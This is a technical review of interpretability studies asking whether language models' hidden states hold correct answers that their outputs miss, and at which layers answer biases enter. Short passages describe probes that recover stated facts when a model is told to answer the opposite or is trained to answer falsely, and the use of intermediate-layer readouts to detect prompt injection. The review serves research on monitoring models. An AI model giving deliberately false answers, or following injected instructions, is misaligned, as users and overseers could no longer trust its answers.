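People usually examine hidden states to find out whether a model's answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than output scores did, with an average relative improvement of 40%. For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table compares two output scores with the probe. P(True) is the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

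| Proposed answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

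The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. P(True) also rated it highly, though it gave "BMW Group" the same score. Some of what the model fails to write is therefore visible in its output when it is asked whether a proposed answer is true. P(True) was the best output score in every setting studied, and it is the main reason the gap for Llama was only 14%.

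The probe had an advantage over the output scores because it was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers and its layer was chosen using further questions, while all three output scores were used as they were. The study's definition of hidden knowledge is stricter than this comparison. It requires the internal score to beat every possible score based on the model's token probabilities, including scores from a trained reader. If the best layer had been the last one, the probe could have been rewritten as a function of the logits, and the knowledge would no longer count as hidden.

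The result is still hard to dismiss. In the probe's training data, the correct answers came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from random sampling. A probe that had merely learned to recognise likely answers would have ranked "Volvo Buses" near the bottom. The probe also outscored the output in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

The practical gain was small, however. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The probe could only choose from the answers the model had sampled, and adding the correct answer wherever it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

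*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, in some cases by 30 to 40 points for questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or wavered between two. Part of this gain over greedy decoding comes from how the questions were selected. On questions that the model usually gets wrong, almost any other way of choosing an answer will look better than greedy decoding, including a random choice. Random choice and majority vote, which the study included, are fairer baselines.

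### Predicting errors from one answer

Orgad and colleagues' main experiment tested whether a probe could distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They trained the probe on hidden states at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The output scores were the average or minimum logit of the written tokens, and P(True). The table gives the AUROC for two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions, sentences with ambiguous pronouns (WinoBias) and maths problems.

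| Model and task | Best output score | Probe at the last token | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe outperformed the best output score in all six cases when applied at the answer itself, by 4 to 33 points. When applied at the last token of the reply, it did worse than the best output score in two of the six. The choice of which token to probe can therefore matter as much as the choice to use hidden states at all.

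The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Across ten datasets, the probes rarely did better than the minimum logit of the answer tokens, which needs no training. They transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Much of what a probe had learned was evidently specific to its training task.

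Training can greatly improve output scores too. In *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test and two of the same models. They trained a small neural network on the 1,000 largest probabilities at every step of the answer, and on the probability and rank of the token the model produced. When Mistral 7B classified film reviews, the network predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.62 for the best untrained score. The gains were smaller on two sets of factual questions, ranging from 2 to 10 points across both models.

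So a large part of the apparent advantage of hidden states may come from training a classifier to read them. The network uses only part of the output, since it sorts the probabilities by size and discards which word each belongs to. But the study doesn't compare the network with a probe on hidden states, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states may hold predictive information that their method misses. Their network had the same trouble with new data, and without further training on the new dataset or model, it did not beat simple probability scores at detecting errors.

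Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether answers from six models were correct. One forest received the hidden state at the answer's first token, taken from the best layer. Another received summaries of the logit lens's readout at every layer, such as its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different tokens. On trivia questions, the summaries predicted correctness better for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, against 0.62 to 0.77 for the hidden states.

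This doesn't mean that hidden states contain less information. The forest's decision trees split on one number at a time, so they are poor at finding a direction spread over thousands of numbers. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, the forest reached only 0.65 from hidden states, while the linear probes of Orgad and colleagues reached 0.75 to 0.83 on the same model and question set, depending on the token position.

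The summaries also included the output. In all six models, the most important features were the entropy of the final layer and the probability it gave to the written token. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier layers together predicted correctness better than the final layer alone, but this compares dozens of layers with one. For Llama 3 8B, the summaries scored 0.790, hardly better than asking the model how confident it was in its answer (0.783). For Llama 2 13B, the summaries scored 0.847, while asking was almost useless (0.512).

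*U-Space* offers a comparison in which neither side learns from correct and incorrect answers. Its internal score uses the Jacobian lens to measure how far a hidden state points towards words of doubt and away from words of certainty. The output score is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. The models reason in writing before they answer, and wrong answers tend to be longer, so the researchers compared only answers of similar length. These are the AUROCs in per cent, averaged over four benchmarks:

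| Model | Output entropy | Internal score | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.1 | 66.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 68.9 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 68.3 |

The internal score was clearly better for one model, slightly worse for another and equal for the third. The product of the two scores beat the better one by 0.7 to 2.1 points, so each contains information the other lacks. This product is the paper's recommended method, so its lead over other methods is not evidence for hidden states alone.

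### Training a reader on both sides

Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *InnerThoughts*. They trained small neural networks to answer multiple-choice questions, each using one of three inputs from Llama 3 70B: the logits of the answer letters, the last hidden state, or the hidden states of all 80 layers at the last position. The table shows accuracy in per cent on algebra problems (AQuA), general knowledge (MMLU), logic puzzles (LogiQA) and continuations of short passages (HellaSwag).

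| Input to the reader | AQuA | MMLU | LogiQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own answer) | 36.5 | 73.9 | 64.3 | 82.2 |
| Answer logits | 37.1 | 73.7 | 64.1 | 83.1 |
| Last hidden state | 43.5 | 73.7 | 65.0 | 85.1 |
| All layers | 47.2 | 74.1 | 66.6 | 87.2 |

On AQuA, training a reader on the five answer logits gained only 0.6 points. Such a reader can correct a preference for certain letters, so letter bias was not the main limit on the model's accuracy. Training on the last hidden state gained 7 points, and training on all layers gained 10.8. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore available from the last state, which can be recovered from the full logit vector except for the state's length. Earlier layers account for the remaining 3.7 points.

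No reader made much difference on MMLU. The gains were largest on benchmarks where the model's two most likely options were closest in probability, and there was little to gain where the model was already confident.

On AQuA, the reader was trained on 68,226 problems, and Chételat and colleagues suggest that it may have learned some of the skills needed to solve them. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model had computed the answers without outputting them. Access to more information also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A simple logistic regression on the last hidden state scored 65.9% on MMLU, 8 points below the model's own answers, even though the unembedding computes those answers from the same state.

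### Why an earlier layer can do better

Chételat and colleagues give three possible reasons why earlier layers add anything. One is that the last state may contain the same information in a form that suits next-token prediction but is harder for other readers to use. Another is that particular layers may specialise in certain abilities. When the researchers applied the logit lens to each layer, accuracy stayed low until layer 35 and then jumped almost to its final level.

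Their other reason is lack of space. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head contributes a vector of 128 numbers. Keeping all these contributions separate would take 80 × 64 × 128 = 655,360 dimensions, but the hidden state has 8,192. Later layers must therefore overwrite some of what earlier ones wrote. We can't infer from this how much information is lost, because many contributions may be redundant.

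Layers before the last also tend to produce better *embeddings*, vectors that represent whole texts for tasks such as search and classification. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested 32 such tasks. In nearly every one, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The study did not test logits. It also compared the best of many layers with a single fixed one, which somewhat favours the intermediate layers.

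Newer studies find that the final layer is often not the best, but they differ on which layer is. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that intermediate layers beat the final one in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 classification tasks, with the best results at about 60% of the model's depth on average. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), quality rose at first, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the end, usually peaking in the last few layers but not always in the final one. A researcher who reads only a middle layer because earlier studies recommend it could therefore choose one where quality has dropped.

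## At which layers answer biases enter

Middle layers may hold more information than the answer shows, and they may also be less biased. The argument for lower bias is that the final layers mainly determine which token to write, so general preferences, such as those for common words or the letter A, enter the computation there. If the middle layers already contain the answer, a readout taken before the final layers should show it without these preferences.

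Every layer adds to the hidden state, so the evidence $s$ and the bias $b$ in an option's logit both build up over the $L$ layers (leaving normalisation aside):

$$z_a = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl(s_{a,\ell} + b_{a,\ell}\bigr)$$

A readout at layer $m$ includes only the terms up to $m$. For it to be more accurate than the output, most of the evidence has to arrive by layer $m$ and most of the bias after it. In the earlier example, the output contains 0.4 of evidence for Madrid and 0.8 of letter bias towards Barcelona, so the output favours Barcelona by 0.4.

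| Where we read | Madrid's lead from evidence | Barcelona's lead from bias | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.4 | 0.8 | Barcelona |
| Middle layer with all the evidence and no bias | 0.4 | 0 | Madrid |
| Middle layer with a quarter of the evidence and half the bias | 0.1 | 0.4 | Barcelona |

In the last row, the middle layer is half as biased as the output but still gives the wrong answer, because most of the evidence is missing.

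### What the last layers add

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, a small open model, that move the output distribution towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. The less confident the model is, the closer its output tends to be to those frequencies. This is sensible because common tokens are the best guess when little other information is available. Since the neurons work in both directions, the last layer can remove a preference for common tokens as well as add one.

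An obvious objection is that training adjusts every layer, and nothing reserves general preferences for the last ones. If $p$ is the output distribution and $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 elsewhere, the error signal at the final hidden state (again without normalisation) is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L} = W_U^\top (p - e_y)$$

The final hidden state is the sum of what all layers add, so each layer receives the training signal from that state directly, plus further signals through the layers above it. If the model gives common words too little probability, layer 3 can learn to correct this just as layer 30 can.

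The unembedding matrix can also learn a bias toward common tokens. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a few directions in this matrix encode each token's average probability, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. A hidden state from any layer can point along one of these directions, and a lens that ends with the unembedding then scores common tokens higher.

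A preference that depends on the model's uncertainty is more likely to enter in the last layers, because that uncertainty is only clear once most layers have run. This reason doesn't apply to a preference that is the same in every context.

The last layers may also lower the probability of a right answer without being biased. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) observed this when GPT-2 models named the capitals of countries, and suggests that it protects against overconfidence. Suppose a model's top answer is right 90% of the time, and the rest of its probability always goes to one alternative. With the usual training loss, $-\ln p$ for the right token, the average loss is 0.47 if the top answer gets a probability of 0.99, but 0.33 if it gets 0.90. A late layer that reduces 0.99 to 0.90 therefore improves the model. The paper tested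 this explanation only on GPT-2 models. Still, a late drop in the right answer's probability is evidence of bias only if another answer overtakes it for reasons unrelated to the question.

For some tasks, the evidence is not complete by the middle layers, contrary to the other half of the argument. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the correct result of a large addition typically appeared only around layers 35 to 40, with a last sharp rise in the final layer, layer 44, so a readout from the middle of the model would typically have missed it.

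### The digit 1

Digits allow a cleaner test of bias, because researchers can make every right answer equally common. In many collections of real-world numbers, the first digit $d$ follows Benford's law:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

In collections of numbers that follow Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in a large training corpus. They then assembled seven kinds of maths problem, each with over 1,000 examples, whose answers contain all ten digits equally often.

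All six open models tested overused small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of the expected 10%. The skew was much stronger in the first wrong digit of wrong answers, and those digits closely followed Benford's law. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to double the last term of a sequence ending in 1.81 and 8.26, but it took 1.81 as the last term.

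To find where the preference arises, Shao and colleagues applied the logit lens to problems on which the model was uncertain. The digit 1 had little support in the middle layers and became strongly favoured in the last few, while larger digits emerged earlier and more gradually. When the researchers started from layers where 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely, 1 again gained probability fastest.

Their choice of problems explains part of this result. They counted a problem as uncertain if, for example, the entropy over digits at layer 26 was above 3.0 bits, close to the 3.3 bits of ten equally likely digits. This excluded problems where a strong preference had already appeared, so any strong preference in the remaining problems had to appear after layer 26. The selection does not explain why 1 rose later and faster than other digits, so that comparison is better evidence.

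Shao and colleagues also scored the feed-forward neurons by how strongly each one favours each digit. Summed over the whole model, the scores correlated closely (0.949) with the digit frequencies in the training text. Because the sum covers every layer, it can't show that the preference arises in the last ones, and it is consistent with the objection that training adjusts all layers.

In a final experiment, switching off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits, reduced the share of 1s in all 16 combinations of model and task, in one case from 21.6% to 10.7%. So these neurons cause some of the surplus. Accuracy hardly changed (−1.4 to +1.3 percentage points).

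### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make the stronger claim that models often compute the right answer and late layers then suppress it. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time, and the base models did about that well. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Instruction tuning raised accuracy only to around 40%, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same problems.

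The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to recover the count from hidden states. The results for Qwen2.5-3B depend on where the probe reads:

| Where the count comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on single tokens of the word, counting only within the token | Above 90% in the first layers |
| Probe on the last token of the word | Above 80% |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | Below 80% |
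| The model's own answer | About 33% |

The probe does worst at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information evidently does not reach that position in a form a linear probe can read. This loss occurs between token positions and is not caused by late layers overriding an answer.

The gap between 80% and 33% also overstates how close the model was to answering correctly. Each probe handles a single letter chosen in advance, while the model has to work out from the prompt which letter to count. Chance levels also differ. Few words contain a rare letter such as "q" twice, so a probe for "q" may only have to distinguish zero from one, and a guess would be right half the time.

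Datta and colleagues did not run a control task, because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. But different words can share a suffix, so a probe could learn that words ending in "-ness" contain the letter "s" at least twice without any general representation of spelling. Accuracy was high for most letters, so suffixes probably do not explain all of it.

For the claim about late layers, they used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, the attention part widened it by about 9 points and the feed-forward part by about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last layer's feed-forward part.

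These averages come from about 100 prompts, all of which the model answered wrongly, so the gap at the output is positive by definition. In early layers, the logit lens usually gives both numbers a probability near zero, so the gap is near zero. It has to widen somewhere in between, even if the model never computed the right count.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took prompts on which the model favoured the right count and copied activations from them into a run with a different word or letter. Copying a useful activation should usually raise the right count's score, but copying that of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently lowered it, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. At least one late component therefore lowers the right answer's score even when the model gets the answer right, though this is a much narrower finding than the paper's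 general claim.

### Why wrong answers alone mislead

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, while a readout from a middle layer gets 600 right.

| | Readout right | Readout wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 510 | 190 | 700 |
| Output wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Across all 1,000 questions, the late layers turned 190 wrong middle-layer readouts into right answers and 90 right readouts into wrong answers. Replacing the output with the readout would therefore mean 100 fewer correct answers. A researcher who examines only the 300 errors sees the 90 harmful changes but none of the 190 helpful ones, and could wrongly conclude that late layers reduce accuracy.

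Even the 90 cases may be weak evidence, since a random guess would be right on about 75 of the 300 errors if each question has four options. The sample of errors also excludes every case in which the late layers helped, because those cases end in a right answer.

Shao and colleagues argue that the wrong answers corrected by pruning in the digit experiment show a causal link between digit bias and errors. The experiment also shows how much it can matter to count the correct answers that pruning made wrong. Their share equals the share of corrected answers minus the change in accuracy. All figures are percentages of the test questions.

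| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, linear equations | 5.05 | 4.37 | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, next term of a sequence | 4.73 | 3.39 | +1.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, evaluating functions | 1.36 | 1.13 | +0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, evaluating functions | 1.69 | 2.09 | −0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, next term of a sequence | 0.54 | 1.96 | −1.42 |

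A change that broke nearly as many answers as it fixed may have done little more than disturb the model. The fall in the number of 1s is better evidence that the neurons matter.

A fair measure has to count both the wrong predictions that become right and the right ones that become wrong. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for each pair of neighbouring layers. In the later layers, more predictions became right than became wrong. The study used models that fill in masked words, so the result may not hold for ordinary language models, which write from left to right, but the same measure would work for them.

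An extreme case of selection is a single question that a model always gets wrong. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed five models a picture of a short slanted line and a column of 11 dots, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot, but most people choose a lower one, and so did all five models. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the logit lens gave the digit 1 a probability of 0.4 to 0.5 around layers 35 to 45 of 64, but by the final layer the probabilities centred on 5.

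The right answer was 1 in every trial, so this curve could reflect either late layers overwriting a right answer or a general preference for 1 in the middle layers. The digit 1 did not lead when the researchers had the model continue "The number five is the", but that phrase names a different number. Watanabe and colleagues recommend separating the two explanations with pictures in which the right dot lies in the middle of the column. If the model did work out the right dot, its late layers moved its answer away from 1, in the opposite direction to the digit bias.

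### Deciding when to trust the middle layer

A middle layer could still be useful if researchers could tell which late changes do harm. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, looked for a way to do this in models that read both images and text. They paired images with false descriptions, such as a red car with text calling it blue, and compared the probabilities of the two answers at each layer.

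When the model wrongly followed the text, the middle layers on average favoured the image. Abrupt late changes also occurred when the model answered correctly, so they did not by themselves indicate an error. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, 85% of the wrong answers shifted towards the text, while 89% of the right answers given despite a false text shifted towards the image. Part of this contrast follows from grouping the cases by final answer. Wrong answers end up favouring the text and right ones the image, so even random late shifts would tend to go in these directions.

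Their correction method does not need to know the right answer. It finds the layer after which the readout changes most abruptly and takes that layer's top token. If $D$ is the token's probability there and $\rho$ is the share of this probability that survives to the output (at most 1), the method gives the earlier layer's logits a weight of

$$\lambda = D\,(1-\rho)$$

and the final logits a weight of $1-\lambda$. If "red" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, then $\rho$ is 0.25 and $\lambda$ is 0.6. If "red" stays at 0.8, $\lambda$ is zero and the output does not change.

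The method improved accuracy by up to 9.4 percentage points on questions with conflicting text and largely preserved it on standard ones. This is better evidence than the direction of the shifts, because the evaluation includes correct answers that the method could have made wrong. However, the image is always right in the researchers' own conflict questions, which favours any method that restores information from the image. A harder test would include misleading images with text that corrects them.

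### Common words in the early layers

The preference for common words, as measured with the tuned lens, is strongest at the start of the network. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues ran four models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer, but only about a third at the output. Almost 80% of these early guesses had changed by the final layer. On this account, the network starts with guesses based on word frequency and replaces them with guesses based on the passage's content, so the bias weakens with depth, contrary to the argument that middle layers are less biased than the output.

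With the logit lens, by contrast, the top tokens in the early layers of the same models were mostly rare ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens, which on average gives common tokens much less probability than the output does, though the gap shrinks with depth. This weakens the digit study, which relied on the logit lens. If the lens gives too little probability to common tokens until the last layers, a preference for 1 that is the same at every layer would appear to grow at the end.

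The tuned lens could be wrong in the other direction. Its early readouts may depend mostly on its constant term, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would favour common words whatever the input. The early guesses could therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

Gupta and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they found that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the output does, but the lens's training would produce that result anyway. Second, they retrained the lens with the influence of the word "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B. The second result is harder to explain as an effect of training, though the test covered only one word.

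Their results on multiple-choice questions bear more directly on answer bias. The four answer letters rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the second half selected one of them. In Pythia 6.9B, the middle layers favoured A. When the model labelled film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

An experiment that didn't use a lens supports this order. The researchers copied hidden states from the film review task into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The set of possible answers is therefore in place before the model chooses between them. At layers in between, there may not yet be much evidence separating the options, and then even a small preference for A decides which one ranks highest in a readout. Swapping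 the options would reveal such a preference at a middle layer, as it does at the output.

### Stereotypes

Unlike a preference for a letter, a social stereotype usually depends on the words in the prompt. Attention has to combine information from those words, and much of that happens before the last layers. Xia used the logit lens to follow questions whose context encourages a stereotyped answer. The effect of the context peaked between layers 15 and 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and between layers 12 and 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, then levelled off. A readout from just after the middle layers would probably contain most of the bias. The exact layers are less certain because the paper defines its measure both as a comparison between answers and as a comparison between runs with and without the context.

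Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, trained small neural networks to predict a model's choice between a stereotyped answer, its opposite and "cannot be determined". They sampled four layers per model. Most of the predictions agreed well with the model's choices, and the few exceptions all came from the earliest layers sampled. Most of these layers therefore already carry information about the biased choice and can't serve as a record from before the bias, though the result doesn't establish where the stereotype enters.

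Studies have located the neurons responsible for bias at different depths. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) places most of them in the topmost layers, 31 and 32. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) finds the 50 most biased neurons spread over 12 to 22 layers, depending on the model, often peaking at intermediate depth. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, bias about physical appearance peaked at layer 4 in one group of neurons.

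Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. *It's How You Ask* (2026) replaced the activations from one version of a prompt with those from a version whose wording is associated with the other gender. The output changed most when the replacement was in layers 0 to 7 of 28. But replacing early activations is almost the same as replacing the prompt, because every later layer works from the new wording, so we should expect a large effect there wherever the bias arises. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a preference for harmless text, which stays near zero through the first half of the network and grows late. That study used the logit lens, which may fail to show the preference in earlier layers even if it is present.

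The most careful check of the original finding that biased attention heads are concentrated in late layers did not confirm it. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) repeated the original method, which scores heads by how much more they contribute to unfair answers than to fair ones. The biased heads' average layer was 11.7 in Qwen2.5 7B and 13.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, while an even spread would give 13.5 and 15.5, respectively. Seven of eight variants of the analysis placed the heads earlier than chance, and none placed them late.

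This is not good evidence for an early location either, because the score may not measure bias. The choice among four prompt wordings explained 64% of the variation in the score. When the model had to answer in one short sentence, almost all the answers labelled unfair named a social group and almost none of the fair ones did, so the score could be tracking the group's name. Switching off the heads that the method selected did not reduce the share of unfair answers. But switching off the heads that scored highest for fair answers stopped the models from refusing to choose between groups, so the test could detect an effect of that kind.

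## When the prompt pushes towards a wrong answer

The biases in the last section arise without any misleading text in the prompt. Researchers can also add misleading text deliberately, such as wrongly labelled examples or a user message that states a false answer. They can then run the same question with and without this text and see at which layers the two runs diverge.

### Wrongly labelled examples

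Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) began this line of work with *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples and then a new text to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that every positive film review might be labelled "negative". They used the logit lens for an *early exit*, which treats the readout at a middle layer as the model's answer.

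Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct, but with swapped labels it followed a similar path at first and then fell. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 14 datasets, with the early exit at layers 30, 16 and 32, respectively.

| Model | Swapped labels, final output | Swapped labels, early exit | Correct labels, final output | Correct labels, early exit |
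|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so GPT-J is the only one of these three models whose gain is clearly more than noise. The other models showed the same pattern, and Llama 2 7B did better with an early exit at layer 19 on all 14 datasets. This study counted every question, including those on which an early exit could do harm, while the studies that looked only at wrong answers did not.

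Even with an early exit at layer 16, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones, more than half of the 28-point gap at the final layer.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the damage in the later layers to certain attention heads. When GPT-J has to classify "beet" after examples that label other vegetables "sport", these heads attend to the label "sport" and raise its score. The researchers picked the five heads that did this most on a toy dataset. Switching them off closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels on the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The selected heads therefore cause a substantial part of the error, but much of it has other causes.

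Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model "knows" the right answer and imitates the wrong one. Another reading is that the early layers classify the text by the ordinary meaning of the labels, and later layers apply the labelling in the examples. If a prompt labels every positive review "negative", then "negative" is arguably the right answer for that prompt. One of their checks fits this reading. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" and kept the labelling wrong, the early exit did no better than chance, because the letters have no ordinary meaning that matches a sentiment.

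Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to observe the same decline in more models, and used intermediate predictions to detect *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in text that the model has to process.

### Facts stated in a passage

A wrong answer can also contradict something the prompt states outright. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether the hidden states still contain the stated fact when this happens. They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, and passages that give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

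The method must find "Laos" and "Peru" in the hidden states and also work out who lives where, so it has two steps. Simple probes at layer 20 of 40 first detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The method then assigns each attribute to the name whose hidden state is most similar to the attribute's along 50 of 5,120 directions. When the researchers exchanged two people's components along these directions, the model also exchanged the two people's attributes in its answers.

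To score a list of decoded facts $A$ against the true list $B$, they used the Jaccard index, the share of all facts in either list that appear in both:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Each passage contains six facts. If the probes get five right and replace the sixth with a false one, the two lists share five facts out of seven, so the score is 0.71. The researchers compared the probes with asking the model about each person.

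| Passage | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| The stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes were trained only on the simple sentences, so their scores on the stories are impressive. But in the passages covered by the last row, the probes recovered all six facts only 9% of the time, compared with 26% before the model's extra training, so that row is less reassuring than it looks.

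Both attacks are also favourable cases for the probes. A model has to represent that Greg is a nurse in order to answer the opposite, and training it to answer questions wrongly gives it little reason to misread the passage. The probes read the hidden states of the passage, so they show that the model took in the facts, but not that the true answer was still present when the model began to write a false one.

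The third test used passages that state the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The probes were biased here too, though much less than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model links a person to a job and how it later answers questions. Probing the hidden states can avoid only the second effect.

### A majority that is wrong

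A harder test is to look for a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt, just as the model gives a wrong answer. Ni and Zou did this in *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), using two-step questions like the one about the Sagrada Familia. The model plays one agent in a written discussion and first completes the sentence alone. If it answers "Madrid", three scripted agents all say "Rome", and a moderator asks it to complete the sentence again. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy. The researchers look for Spain, the bridge, in the hidden state just before the second answer.

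They used only facts for which the model could complete both steps and the whole sentence. This left 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595 facts, depending on the model. For each model, they chose the layers and the types of question using a separate set of facts with different bridges, and recorded their choices and hypotheses in a file before running the test.

Their measure counts how often the bridge is among the lens's top 100 tokens, less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. They subtract the same count for a control, the bridge of an unrelated fact of the same type, such as Japan. Averaged over the chosen layers $B$, the score for one answer is:

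$$R = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(\text{Spain}) \le 100] - \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(\text{Japan}) \le 100]\Bigr)$$

Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. For Qwen3.5-4B, $B$ contains eight layers. If Spain is in the top 100 at seven of them and Japan at one, the score is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. The table gives the average score for agents that gave in, meaning they switched from the right answer to the majority's.

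| Model | Agents that gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

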